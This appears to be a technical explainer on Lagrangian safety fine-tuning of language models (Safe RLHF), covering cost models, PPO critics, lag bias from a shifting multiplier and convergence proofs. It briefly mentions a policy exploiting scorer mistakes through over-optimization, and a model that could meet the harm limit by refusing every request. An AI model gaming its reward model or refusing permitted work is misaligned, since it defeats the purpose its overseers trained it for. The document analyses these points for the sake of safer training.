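# Do shifting safety weights bias value estimates in Lagrangian language model fine-tuning?

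## How Lagrangian fine-tuning trades helpfulness against harm

Lagrangian fine-tuning trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average measured harm under a limit. Training maximizes a helpfulness score minus a weighted harm score. The weight, a non-negative multiplier λ, rises while average harm exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. The method is named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange, whose multipliers turn a constrained optimization problem into an unconstrained one.

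The technique came to language models from safe reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error within set limits. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined it with the feedback-based training already used for chat assistants and applied it to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The procedure relies on critics, networks that predict the final score of a partly written response. A critic trained under one value of λ may be out of date once λ changes, and how much that matters depends on the details of the training step.

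### Learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard procedure (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first use example answers to train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and fit a reward model to those judgments. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action.

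A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A gap of 2 points between two responses' scores corresponds to a probability of about 88% that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Because only the gap affects this probability, adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

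That doesn't matter when the goal is to maximize a score, but it is a problem when the score must stay under a limit. Dai and colleagues therefore have annotators compare two responses for harm and also label each one as harmful or harmless. They use both kinds of data to train a second scorer, the cost model C(x, y). The loss is lower when the model gives the more harmful response a higher cost, and when it gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The labels act like comparisons with an imaginary response whose cost is zero.

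Safety labels make the cost model much more accurate. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model on the harm comparisons alone and found that the sign of its score matched the human safety label only 55.4% of the time. With the labels included, the first-round cost model reached 95.62%. The second- and third-round cost models reached about 85% on harder prompts that researchers had written to provoke failures. A limit on cost therefore applies to a model's score, which can misclassify a harmful response as safe or a safe one as harmful.

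Training separate scorers for helpfulness and harm requires separate data for each. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and a detailed, accurate recipe ranks high on helpfulness but is extremely harmful. Annotators agreed on whether a response was safe in 81.68% of cases, but they agreed on helpfulness rankings in only 62.39% and harmlessness rankings in only 60.91%, so both scorers learn from noisy judgments.

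### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Ideally every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues state that goal first and then give it up, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every possible response. They put a limit on the average in its place:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b.

E is the average over the training prompts and the responses that the current policy generates. The limit b was 0 in the first round of Safe RLHF and −3 in the next two. A limit of −3 requires responses to score, on average, well within the harmless range.

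A policy can satisfy an expected-cost constraint of this kind and still produce severely harmful responses. For example, if nine responses each have a cost of −4 and a tenth, severely harmful response has a cost of 20, the average is −1.6, which meets a limit of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) makes this objection to Safe RLHF and related methods that constrain the average cost.

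Call the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit J, so that J = E[C] − b. The Lagrangian is

L = E[R] − λJ, with λ ≥ 0.

Training maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over λ, which reproduces the constrained problem. If a policy breaks the limit, J is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy stays under the limit, J is negative and L is smallest at λ = 0, where only the reward remains. Where the limit binds, λ settles at the amount of reward the policy gives up per unit of cost avoided. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) accordingly calls the multiplier the price of cost.

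Changing the safety weight can reverse the ranking of two responses, because the objective is the reward minus the weight times the harm score. For example, a full answer to a risky question might have a reward of 4 and a harm score of 1, while a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a harm score of −2. The full answer then ranks higher only if the weight is below 1.

| | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ × cost at λ = 0.5 | Reward − λ × cost at λ = 2 |
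|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Cautious answer | 1 | −2 | 2 | 5 |

Training favours the full answer at λ = 0.5 and the cautious one at λ = 2. At λ = 1, both score 3. The responses and the two scorers are the same in every column.

### PPO, critics and advantages

Safe RLHF updates its policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes a token more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one. The difference between the actual and expected results is called the token's advantage.

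The expectation comes from the critic. Lambert describes the critic in PPO as an additional copy of the language model that predicts, at each token, the score still to come. A less resource-intensive option, used in the pseudocode of *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), is a value head, an extra output on the policy network that shares its parameters. Either kind of critic learns by regression. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives the usual form, a squared error between the prediction at a token and the sum of the rewards that followed. The critic therefore learns from responses the policy has already written, and its predictions lag whenever the policy or the reward changes.

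Besides the reward model's score, PPO for language models uses a penalty that ties the policy to a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood when the reinforcement learning began. The penalty guards against over-optimization. As Dai and colleagues note, the scorers predict human judgments correctly only within a certain range, and a policy that trains against them for too long can learn to exploit their mistakes. For token t the penalty uses

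kₜ = −ln(π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ)),

where π(yₜ) is the probability that the policy gives the token and π₀(yₜ) is the probability under the reference model. The term is negative when the policy favours a token more than the reference model does. Its average over the policy's own responses is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Ordinary RLHF gives each token a reward of βkₜ, with β setting the strength of the tie, and adds R(x, y) at the last token. Since each token adds to the penalty on average, long responses pay more than short ones.

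Almost the whole score thus arrives at the end, and PPO has to spread the credit over the tokens before it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) does this. Let Vₜ be the critic's prediction just before token t, and rₜ the reward at that token. The prediction error at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

and for a response of n tokens the advantage is

Aₜ = δₜ + ℓδₜ₊₁ + ℓ²δₜ₊₂ + … + ℓⁿ⁻ᵗδₙ.

*CDE* (2025) gives the formula in this token-by-token form, with an added discount factor on later rewards. Lambert explains that this factor is 1 in virtually all RLHF because the reward model scores the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to count some tokens for less. The GAE parameter ℓ lies between 0 and 1. Papers usually write it as λ, which can cause confusion here because the multiplier uses the same letter.

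For example, if a three-token response earns a final score of 4 and the critic predicted 2, then 3, then 3.5, the prediction errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With ℓ = 1, the first token's advantage is the sum of these errors, 2, which equals the final score minus the first prediction because the later predictions cancel. With ℓ = 0, the advantage is 1, the rise from the first prediction to the second, and the final score has no direct effect. With ℓ = 0.95, it is about 1.93. A lower ℓ makes the advantage depend more on the critic's later predictions, so errors in those predictions can distort it more.

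PPO then multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to a narrow band to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Safe RLHF uses a band of plus or minus 10%, so once the probability of a token with a positive advantage is 10% above its starting value for that batch, raising it further doesn't improve the objective.

Some algorithms do not use a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average, which saves the memory a critic would use.

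### One training step of Safe RLHF

The step begins with a batch of prompts, to each of which the policy writes two responses. The reward model and the cost model score every response, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL term. Dai and colleagues then build two streams of per-token signals, one for reward and one for cost:

r̂ₜ = rₜ + (β/2)kₜ

ĉₜ = cₜ − (β/2)kₜ

Here rₜ and cₜ are zero until the last token, where they equal R(x, y) and C(x, y). The KL term is split equally between the reward and cost streams, so drifting from the reference model both lowers the reward and raises the cost.

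Next, GAE turns the reward stream into reward advantages Aʳ and the cost stream into cost advantages Aᶜ. The policy update favours tokens for which

(Aʳ − λAᶜ)/(1 + λ)

is high. The division leaves the direction of the update alone and controls its size. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), which proposed the same rescaling for robotics-style tasks, gives the reason: a large λ can otherwise change the parameters so much in one step that learning becomes unstable. After the division, reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), and the two always add up to 1. At λ = 0.5 two thirds of the weight falls on reward, and at λ = 2 two thirds falls on cost.

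The division also explains the split KL term. Putting the two streams into the same formula gives

(r̂ₜ − λĉₜ)/(1 + λ)

= [rₜ − λcₜ + (β/2)kₜ + λ(β/2)kₜ]/(1 + λ)

= (rₜ − λcₜ)/(1 + λ) + (β/2)kₜ.

The factor 1 + λ cancels, so the KL term has a weight of β/2 whatever λ is. If the whole term were in the reward stream, its weight would be β/(1 + λ), and each increase in λ would weaken the penalty for diverging from the reference model. In the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues instead add the full βkₜ to the reward and subtract the full βkₜ from the cost, which by the same algebra gives a weight of β. Both versions list β as 0.1, so the effective weight is 0.1 under the conference version's equations and 0.05 under the other version's, regardless of λ.

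The order of clipping and subtraction also matters when reimplementing the update. The published loss clips the reward and cost terms separately, taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values in each, and then subtracts the cost term. Subtraction turns the cost term's minimum into a maximum, so when a token has a positive cost advantage, clipping no longer stops its probability from falling past the edge of the clipping range. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes a simpler method that combines the two advantages, divides by 1 + λ, and passes the result to PPO as an ordinary advantage.

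The policy update also includes a supervised loss on ordinary instruction-following data, which λ does not affect. Last comes the multiplier:

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α λₖ J,

where k counts the steps and α is the multiplier's learning rate. Safe RLHF estimates J from a moving average of recent cost scores, which smooths the signal and also delays it. Working with ln λ keeps λ above zero without any further rule. The extra factor λₖ is what calculus gives for the slope of λJ with respect to ln λ, and it makes the multiplier more sensitive the larger it already is. With α = 0.04, the value in the later rounds, and an average cost 2 points over the limit, one step takes λ from 0.5 to about 0.52, a rise of 4%. The same excess takes λ from 2 to about 2.35, a rise of 17%.

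### One critic or two

Safe RLHF computes separate advantages for reward and cost, using a separate critic to predict each. The multiplier λ enters only when the policy update combines the two advantages. The alternative is a mixed critic, a single network that learns to predict reward minus λ times cost. This can save a lot of memory with language models, since a second critic may require another full copy of the model.

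If critics were perfect, using separate reward and cost critics or one mixed critic would make no difference. GAE is linear in rewards and predictions, so with the same ℓ for both streams, Aʳ − λAᶜ is exactly the advantage that a mixed critic would give if it predicted the reward critic's value minus λ times the cost critic's value. The two designs differ in their prediction errors. A mixed critic's target changes whenever λ changes, even if the policy stays the same.

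Suppose the policy gives the full answer and the cautious answer from earlier equally often. Their average reward is 2.5 and their average cost is −0.5, so at λ = 0.5 a well-trained mixed critic predicts 2.75 for the prompt. If λ then rises to 2, a far bigger jump than one step would make, the correct prediction becomes 3.5, but the mixed critic still predicts 2.75 until it has relearned. This error, which comes from earlier values of λ, is lag bias. Separate reward and cost critics still predict 2.5 and −0.5, and combining their predictions at λ = 2 gives 3.5 immediately.

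Researchers in safe reinforcement learning noticed this problem before anyone trained language models this way. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* notes that earlier work by Tessler and colleagues (2018) and Paternain and colleagues (2019) used a single value estimator on the combined reward, and departs from this approach because λ may change quickly. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains one critic for the main objective and one for each constraint, so that adjusting the multipliers does not suddenly rescale any critic's learning target. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gets a similar result with one network and two output heads. Separate critics avoid the lag caused by changes in λ, but they still lag behind the policy as it changes.

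For years, practitioners chose between mixed and separate critics by judgment. *Why Dedicated Critics* presents what it describes as the first theoretical analysis of the choice, and proves that drift in the multipliers biases the mixed design but not the separate one. In its experiments on a simulated power system, separate critics satisfied the constraints and the mixed critic did not. The proof does not by itself explain this result, because three distinct claims must be checked to link a shifting λ to a model that breaks its limit.

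One question is whether the critic's value estimate differs systematically from the score the current policy would get at the current λ. In the example, it differs by 0.75.

Another question is whether the average policy update points in a different direction from the one the current Lagrangian would give. A wrong value prediction does not necessarily cause this. At λ = 2, the outdated critic gives the full answer an advantage of −0.75 instead of −1.5, and the cautious answer 2.25 instead of 1.5. Both are too high by 0.75, so the gap between them is still 3. Adding the same amount to the advantage of every response to a prompt leaves the average update unchanged. When ℓ is below 1, errors can also reach the advantages through the critic's later predictions, and these may not cancel.

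The remaining claim is about whether the finished model's expected cost exceeds the limit. A biased update doesn't necessarily lead to this, because λ keeps rising as long as the measured cost is too high. The model can also exceed the limit when updates are unbiased, because the multiplier can overshoot and swing back, training can stop while the cost is above the limit, or the cost model can misjudge harm. We therefore need a proof about critics to establish whether the value estimate is biased, and a separate count of violations to establish whether the finished model exceeds the limit.

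## What convergence proofs require of the learning speeds

Lagrangian training adjusts the critic, the policy and λ at once, and each one's target depends on at least one of the others. Convergence proofs handle this interdependence by assuming timescale separation, which means that the three learn at sufficiently different speeds. The analysis of any one quantity can then treat the slower ones as fixed and the faster ones as already converged.

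### One fast variable and one slow variable

The basic theorem belongs to stochastic approximation, the mathematics of improving an estimate step by step from noisy observations. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, illustrate it with a pair of coupled updates. Write u for the fast variable and w for the slow one:

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + ηₖ(F(uₖ, wₖ) + noise)

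wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + εₖ(G(uₖ, wₖ) + noise)

F and G are the average directions of the two updates, and the noise has mean zero given everything that has happened so far. The step sizes ηₖ and εₖ must satisfy three conditions:

∑ηₖ = ∑εₖ = ∞,

∑ηₖ² < ∞ and ∑εₖ² < ∞,

εₖ/ηₖ → 0.

Because the steps add up to infinity, the variables can move as far as they need to reach the solution. The effect of the noise dies out because the squares of the steps add up to a finite number. Under the last condition, w barely moves in the time u needs to settle. Steps of 1/k^0.6 for u and 1/k for w meet all three conditions. The ratio of w's step to u's is then 1/k^0.4, which is about 0.06 after a thousand steps and 0.004 after a million.

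The theorem also requires the fast variable u to settle at an equilibrium u*(w) when w is held fixed at any value, and a small change in w must move that equilibrium only slightly. The slow variable w must have a stable equilibrium w* when it is updated as though u always equalled u*(w). If these conditions hold and both variables stay bounded, the pair (u, w) converges to (u*(w*), w*) with probability one.

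The mixed critic from the earlier example fits this pattern, with the critic's prediction as u and the multiplier λ as w. With the policy frozen, the average reward stays at 2.5 and the average cost at −0.5, so F(u, λ) = 2.5 + 0.5λ − u. For any fixed λ, the prediction settles at 2.5 + 0.5λ. Each critic step closes a fraction ηₖ of the remaining gap, while each multiplier step moves the target by an amount proportional to εₖ, so the critic's lag disappears as εₖ/ηₖ goes to zero.

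Chow and colleagues use the theorem to minimize an expected cost while limiting a second cost in the worst cases, which is stricter than the expected-cost constraint of Safe RLHF. Their actor-critic algorithm (the actor is the policy) has four learning speeds. The critic is fastest, followed by a parameter that marks where the worst cases begin, then the policy, and finally the multiplier. The three conditions apply to each neighbouring pair. The critic is mixed because it learns a cost that already contains the λ-weighted penalty. An earlier version of the method had a second value estimator for the constraint, but Chow and colleagues dropped it, arguing that it adds approximation error and slows convergence. This is a real argument for mixed critics, but it covers only the errors present when λ is fixed.

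They prove that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal one, assuming, among other things, that the critic's approximation error goes to zero. Because the critic's accuracy is at least partly a premise of the theorem, it cannot be cited as a result.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives a simpler scheme with three speeds, which is closer to what language model developers do. Its mixed critic predicts the discounted sum of r − λc. The critic has the largest step size and the multiplier has the smallest.

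The algorithm uses a single critic because some constraints concern quantities, such as a robot's average torque, that do not break down into the step-by-step sums a critic can learn. It therefore guides the policy with a discounted sum of penalties, but updates the multiplier using the original constraint, measured on complete runs.

The convergence proof takes the three quantities in order of speed:

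1. The critic is fastest, so the proof holds the policy and λ fixed. For a fixed policy and a fixed λ, the critic's learning rule brings its predictions steadily closer to the correct ones, and the critic converges.
2. The policy comes next. The proof holds λ fixed, replaces the critic by its converged version, and shows that the policy converges too.
3. The multiplier moves last, with the policy and the critic both settled for each value of λ.

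The first step of the proof removes lag bias by assumption, which is valid in the limit because the ratio of the learning speeds goes to zero. But the proof gives no estimate of the error after any finite number of steps.

The proof establishes convergence to a feasible fixed point, meaning a policy that meets the limit and that further training would leave unchanged. This may not be the best such policy. Feasibility depends on the assumption that every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the constraint. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a torque limit. Applying no torque meets the limit, so the assumption is safe if gradient descent can reach that behaviour from any starting point. A language model that can learn to refuse every request might likewise satisfy the assumption, provided the cost model scores refusals below the limit and training can always reach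 that behaviour. If the assumption fails, training may settle at a policy that breaks the limit however large λ grows. Tessler and colleagues say that the constraint then only regularizes the policy, with the largest permitted λ setting the strength.

Their own experiments did not follow the order in the proof.

| | Critic | Policy | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the proof | Fastest | Middle | Slowest |
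| Learning rate, grid world | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.000025 |
| Learning rate, robot tasks | 0.00015 | 0.0003 | 0.0000005 |

The critic's learning rate was half the policy's in both settings. A learning rate is only a rough guide to speed, since the distance a parameter moves also depends on the size of its gradient, but there is no sign in these figures that the critic learned much faster than the policy. The multiplier learned slowly, as the theorem requires, but its learning rate barely shrank. In the robot tasks it fell by one part in a billion per update, or at most 0.1% over a run of a million samples.

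The method still worked fairly well. In six simulated robot tasks with a torque limit of 25%, three final policies were under the limit and three were slightly over it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. The experiments never varied the order of the learning speeds, so we can't tell from them whether that order contributed to the excess.

### How fast the error shrinks

A theorem about the limit is of little use for a short training run. Finite-time analyses instead bound the error after a given number of steps. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic...*, do this for the usual order, in which the critic learns fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. Their mixed critic is linear, meaning its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. They also show that when the multipliers change, the critic's target moves by at most a constant times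 that change, so the target moves slowly if the multipliers do.

The best rate comes from critic steps that shrink as t^−0.4, policy steps that shrink as t^−0.6 and multiplier steps that shrink as 1/t. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, three terms then decide how fast the bound on the squared gradient of the Lagrangian falls:

- noise in the fast updates, t^−0.4;
- the gap between critic and policy speeds, t^−2(0.6−0.4) = t^−0.4;
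- the gap between policy and multiplier speeds, t^−(1−0.6) = t^−0.4.

Moving two speeds closer together makes one of these terms shrink more slowly. For instance, with a policy exponent of 0.5, the second term would fall only as t^−0.2. Ignoring constants, it would be about 0.06 after a million steps instead of 0.004.

At a rate of t^−0.4, a tenfold reduction in the bound takes about 316 times as many steps. Wu and colleagues had found the same rate for actor-critic training without constraints, so adding the constraint and its multiplier does not worsen the proven rate. However, the schedule with the best finite-time rate shrinks critic steps as t^−0.4, and the squares of these steps add up to infinity, which violates a condition of the classical theorem.

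The bound is also weaker than it may seem. It applies to the best policy encountered during training, which need not be the last, and it cannot fall below a floor set by what the linear critic cannot represent. The gradient is taken with respect to the policy at the current multiplier λ, so a small gradient means that the policy is nearly stationary for that λ, but its average cost can still exceed the limit.

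The multiplier itself may converge more slowly than these figures suggest. Many analyses assume that the slow update is contractive, meaning it brings any two starting points closer together by a fixed factor. In *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Chandak (2025) assumes only that the update does not push them further apart, and lists Lagrangian optimization among the applications. The guarantee covers the last iterate, but the bound on its mean squared residual (how far one more slow update would move the variable) falls only at a rate close to k^−1/4, where k is the number of steps. For contractive updates, the best known bound on the squared distance to the solution falls as 1/k. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as many steps under Chandak's weaker assumption, compared with twice as many for contractive updates.

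### Reversing the policy and the critic

The usual order, in which the critic learns faster than the policy, imitates policy iteration, a classical method that fully evaluates the current policy before improving it. Critic-actor methods reverse the speeds. They imitate value iteration, in which the policy adapts fully to the current value estimates before the estimates take a small step.

*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025) extends this order to constrained problems. It requires the ratio of the critic's step size to the policy's, and of the multiplier's to the critic's, to go to zero, so the multiplier λ is still the slowest of the three. The critic is again mixed. The proofs therefore allow either the policy or the critic to be faster, but in both cases λ changes more slowly than the critic that has to track it.

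Panda and Bhatnagar's policy steps shrink as √(ln n)/n^0.5 and their critic steps as 1/n^0.5, up to constants. The ratio of critic to policy steps is therefore 1/√(ln n), which goes to zero but is still about 0.27 after a million steps, so the separation the proof requires can be very mild in practice. With multiplier steps of 1/n, reducing the critic's mean squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as many steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Methods that run the policy and the critic at the same speed had already reached this rate in problems without constraints, but Panda and Bhatnagar object that such methods don't guarantee that the parameters remain stable in the long run.

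This work makes it less strange that Tessler and colleagues used slow critics in their experiments, which seems at odds with their own proof. However, it does not cover those critics, because it assumes a linear critic and shrinking step sizes.

### Constant step sizes

Developers often keep step sizes constant or nearly constant. Constant steps violate two classical conditions, that the squared step sizes have a finite sum and that the ratio of slow to fast step sizes goes to zero. The parameters then approach a neighbourhood of the solution and keep moving within it.

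Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, bound the size of that neighbourhood. Once the influence of the starting point has faded, and if the slow step ε is no larger than the fast step η, the mean squared error of both variables is at most a constant times

η + ε²/η².

The first term comes from noise in the fast variable, and the second from movement of the target it tracks. For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, both terms equal 0.01. Raising ε to 0.005 increases the second term to 0.25, while lowering ε below 0.001 helps little because the noise term remains. In general, the second term is smaller than the first when ε is below η^1.5.

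Nonlinearity can increase the error that noise in the fast variable causes in the slow one. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024) showed in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* that in the linear case, the variance of the slow variable depends only on its own step size. Lamouri and colleagues construct a nonlinear example in which the squared error is of order η, the fast step size, however slow the other variable is. A very slow multiplier can therefore still pick up error from a noisy policy or critic.

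Averaging over a long run reduces the random scatter, but Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, show that the scatter is generally not centred on the solution. Noise pushes the variables to both sides of the solution, and where the update rule is curved, the effects on the two sides do not cancel. The resulting displacement has terms proportional to η, ε and ε²/η. Halving both step sizes keeps their ratio fixed and halves the leading error. One can therefore cancel that error by running the procedure at both settings, doubling the average from the smaller-step run and subtracting the average from the larger-step run, though for a language model this would mean two training runs.

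The last of Madhusudanarao and Singh's terms is smaller than the ε²/η² of Lamouri and colleagues. The results are compatible because the larger term is part of an upper bound that Lamouri and colleagues prove tight only for ε up to η^1.5. The two analyses also make different assumptions about noise. Madhusudanarao and Singh assume that the learner does not influence the data it receives, but a language model in this kind of training generates its own data. Lamouri and colleagues allow for such influence.

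Whether an algorithm converges to a point or only to a neighbourhood matters for a safety limit. When the limit binds, the solution lies exactly on it, so a neighbourhood of the solution will usually contain some policies that meet the limit and some that violate it.

### Why the average can converge when the last model does not

There is a further problem that has nothing to do with noise. Let u be a policy parameter and w the multiplier, each measured from its value at the solution, so that either can be negative. Let the Lagrangian be uw, the simplest case in which each variable's gradient is the other variable. The policy climbs and the multiplier descends, both with step η:

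uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + ηwₖ

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηuₖ

Squaring and adding gives

uₖ₊₁² + wₖ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(uₖ² + wₖ²).

The point circles the solution and moves slightly outward at every step. Starting from u = 1, w = 0 with η = 0.1, it completes a full turn in about 63 steps and ends 1.37 from the solution. The average of the 63 points before that endpoint is only 0.06 from the solution, because positions on opposite sides nearly cancel.

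With a fixed step size, the spiral eventually grows large enough that the average also moves away from the solution. If the step size is 1/√T for a run of T steps, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of at most 1.65 over the run, and the average ends within about 2.65/√T of the solution. The last point is still no closer to the solution than the first. If the multiplier's update uses the new u instead of the old one, the points still circle the solution but no longer drift outward.

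*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the general version of this example. The matrix that describes one step has eigenvalues 1 ± iηs, where s measures how strongly the two variables interact, and their magnitude always exceeds 1. Li and colleagues argue that this matters for safe RLHF because developers deploy the last model. Deploying an average over policies would mean keeping every saved model and picking one at random for each response. The guarantee for averaged policies does not extend to averaging the networks' weights.

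Slowing the multiplier does not help in the pure example. With steps η and ε the eigenvalues are 1 ± i√(ηε), and the point still spirals outward. The two-timescale theorem does not apply here, since for a frozen w other than zero u drifts forever and has no equilibrium. Suppose the objective also contains a penalty −κu²/2, which pulls u back towards its solution value. The updates become

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + η(wₖ − κuₖ)

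wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − εuₖ

and the product of the eigenvalues is 1 − ηκ + ηε. For small η the last iterate now converges if ε is below κ and spirals outward if ε is above it. With κ = 0.05, a multiplier step of 0.01 works and one of 0.1 does not. Here a slow multiplier does what the theorem says it should, once something else has made the fast process stable.

In RLHF the KL penalty provides this kind of pull, but it can be too weak. Li and colleagues built a problem with one prompt and two responses, in which the policy may choose the more rewarding response at most 30% of the time. With a KL weight of 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both variables, standard updates kept oscillating. Their optimistic variant, which corrects each update with a prediction of the next gradient, converged.

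The same thing can happen in larger problems. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports an experiment in which a standard method, NPG-PD, ended with a policy that violated its constraint because of oscillation. According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the convergence proof for NPG-PD allows the policy and the multiplier to learn at the same speed, but it applies to the average iterate and requires exact gradients.

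### Assumptions that large networks break

Some of the premises carry over to language models easily enough, because responses have a maximum length, scores are bounded in practice, and token probabilities vary smoothly with the network's outputs. Other premises do not carry over, and without them the theorems do not show whether training converges.

Chow and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues, for example, both keep parameters bounded by projecting the policy's parameters back into a fixed bounded set after each update and capping the multiplier λ. A cap on λ is easy to add to any training script, but projecting billions of network weights is not normal practice. The weights of a finite run are finite, so they fit within some bounded set, but the constants in the error bounds grow with the size of that set.

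Exact gradients would require an average over every possible response to every prompt. Li and colleagues instead allow a small error in each policy update, and so prove convergence only to a neighbourhood. They also assume that every possible response has at least some minimum probability, and their error term depends on that minimum. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and many responses are far less likely.

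The proofs with linear critics rely on the critic having exactly one correct setting for each policy and each λ, and on its updates moving reliably towards that setting. A neural critic has no such guarantee, because its features change as it learns. Similarly, a large policy network may have many local optima for a frozen λ, and a small change in λ could move training from one to another. The smooth equilibrium u*(w) in the two-timescale theorem may then not exist.

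A value head on the policy network violates the theorems' assumptions in a more basic way. The policy and the critic then share parameters, so an update to the policy changes the critic's predictions even if the critic's own learning rate is zero. No choice of learning rates can make one a fast variable and the other a slow one. Tessler and colleagues used this design in their grid world, where the policy and the critic shared all but their final layers.

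## How a changing multiplier biases a value estimate

The convergence proofs show that lag bias vanishes in the limit, but they give little information about its size in a run of ordinary length. A simplified model that can be solved exactly gives some idea of that size. It holds the policy fixed, tracks a mixed critic's prediction for one prompt, and assumes that every update removes the same fraction of the critic's error. Real critics are more complicated because an update for one prompt also changes the predictions for others.

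### A steadily rising multiplier

Let V_R be the policy's expected reward on the prompt and V_C its expected cost. The mixed critic of Tessler and colleagues has a fixed target, V_R − λV_C, as long as the policy and λ stay fixed. Suppose instead that λ rises by δ at every update. Let mₖ be the critic's prediction at update k, and let b be the fraction of its error that one update closes. (In this section b is not the cost limit, and δ without a subscript is not GAE's prediction error.) Then

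mₖ₊₁ = mₖ + b(V_R − λₖV_C − mₖ)

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + δ.

Write eₖ = mₖ − (V_R − λₖV_C) for the critic's error. Subtracting the new target from the new prediction gives

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − b)eₖ + δV_C.

Each critic update removes a fraction b of the error, and each rise in λ puts δV_C back. The two balance when

e = δV_C/b.

At that point the prediction equals V_R − (λ − δ/b)V_C, which is the correct value for the earlier multiplier λ − δ/b.

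If b = 0.05, δ = 0.02 and V_C = 3, each rise in λ adds 0.06 to the error. Starting from a correct prediction, the error reaches 0.77 after 20 updates and 1.14 after 60, and it settles at 1.2. By then, the critic's implied λ trails the real one by 0.4, or 20 updates. The value of δ is realistic because it matches the earlier Safe RLHF example, where one step took λ from 0.5 to about 0.52. Safe RLHF itself avoids this error by using separate critics. The value of b is only illustrative. If the critic makes four updates for each change in λ, it closes about 19% of its error between changes, and the lag bias drops from 1.2 to 0.32.

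While λ rises, the error has the same sign as V_C. The critic predicts too high a value for prompts that tend to draw harmful responses and too low a value for prompts that draw harmless ones. In a batch that contains both kinds, the errors can average to nearly zero even when individual predictions are off by more than a point, so a small mean error does not rule out lag bias.

The lag grows if the critic learns from bootstrapped targets, which are built partly from its own predictions at later tokens. Those predictions are out of date too. Suppose GAE with parameter ℓ supplies the targets. In the same simplified model, the prediction made j tokens before the last one is eventually out of date by

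(δ/b)(1 + (1 − ℓ)j).

With ℓ = 0.95, a prediction made 100 tokens before the last one would trail λ by 2.4 instead of 0.4, if λ keeps rising for long enough. Training the critic on the final score alone (ℓ = 1) removes the extra term.

### When the multiplier stops or swings

Once λ stops moving, nothing adds to the error, and each update multiplies it by 1 − b. With b = 0.05, the error halves about every 14 updates, and an error of 1.2 falls below 0.1 after 49. Lag bias therefore fades if λ settles and the critic keeps learning.

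If λ oscillates, the critic follows with a delay and a smaller swing. For a cycle of P updates, the swing in the critic's implied λ is roughly

1/√(1 + (2π/(bP))²)

times the swing in λ. The table uses b = 0.05 and V_C = 3 again and lets λ swing by 0.5 either side of its average.

| Length of λ's cycle | Critic's swing as a share of λ's | Delay | Largest value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 updates | 99% | 20 updates | 0.19 |
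| 100 updates | 63% | 15 updates | 1.19 |
| 20 updates | 16% | 5 updates | 1.52 |

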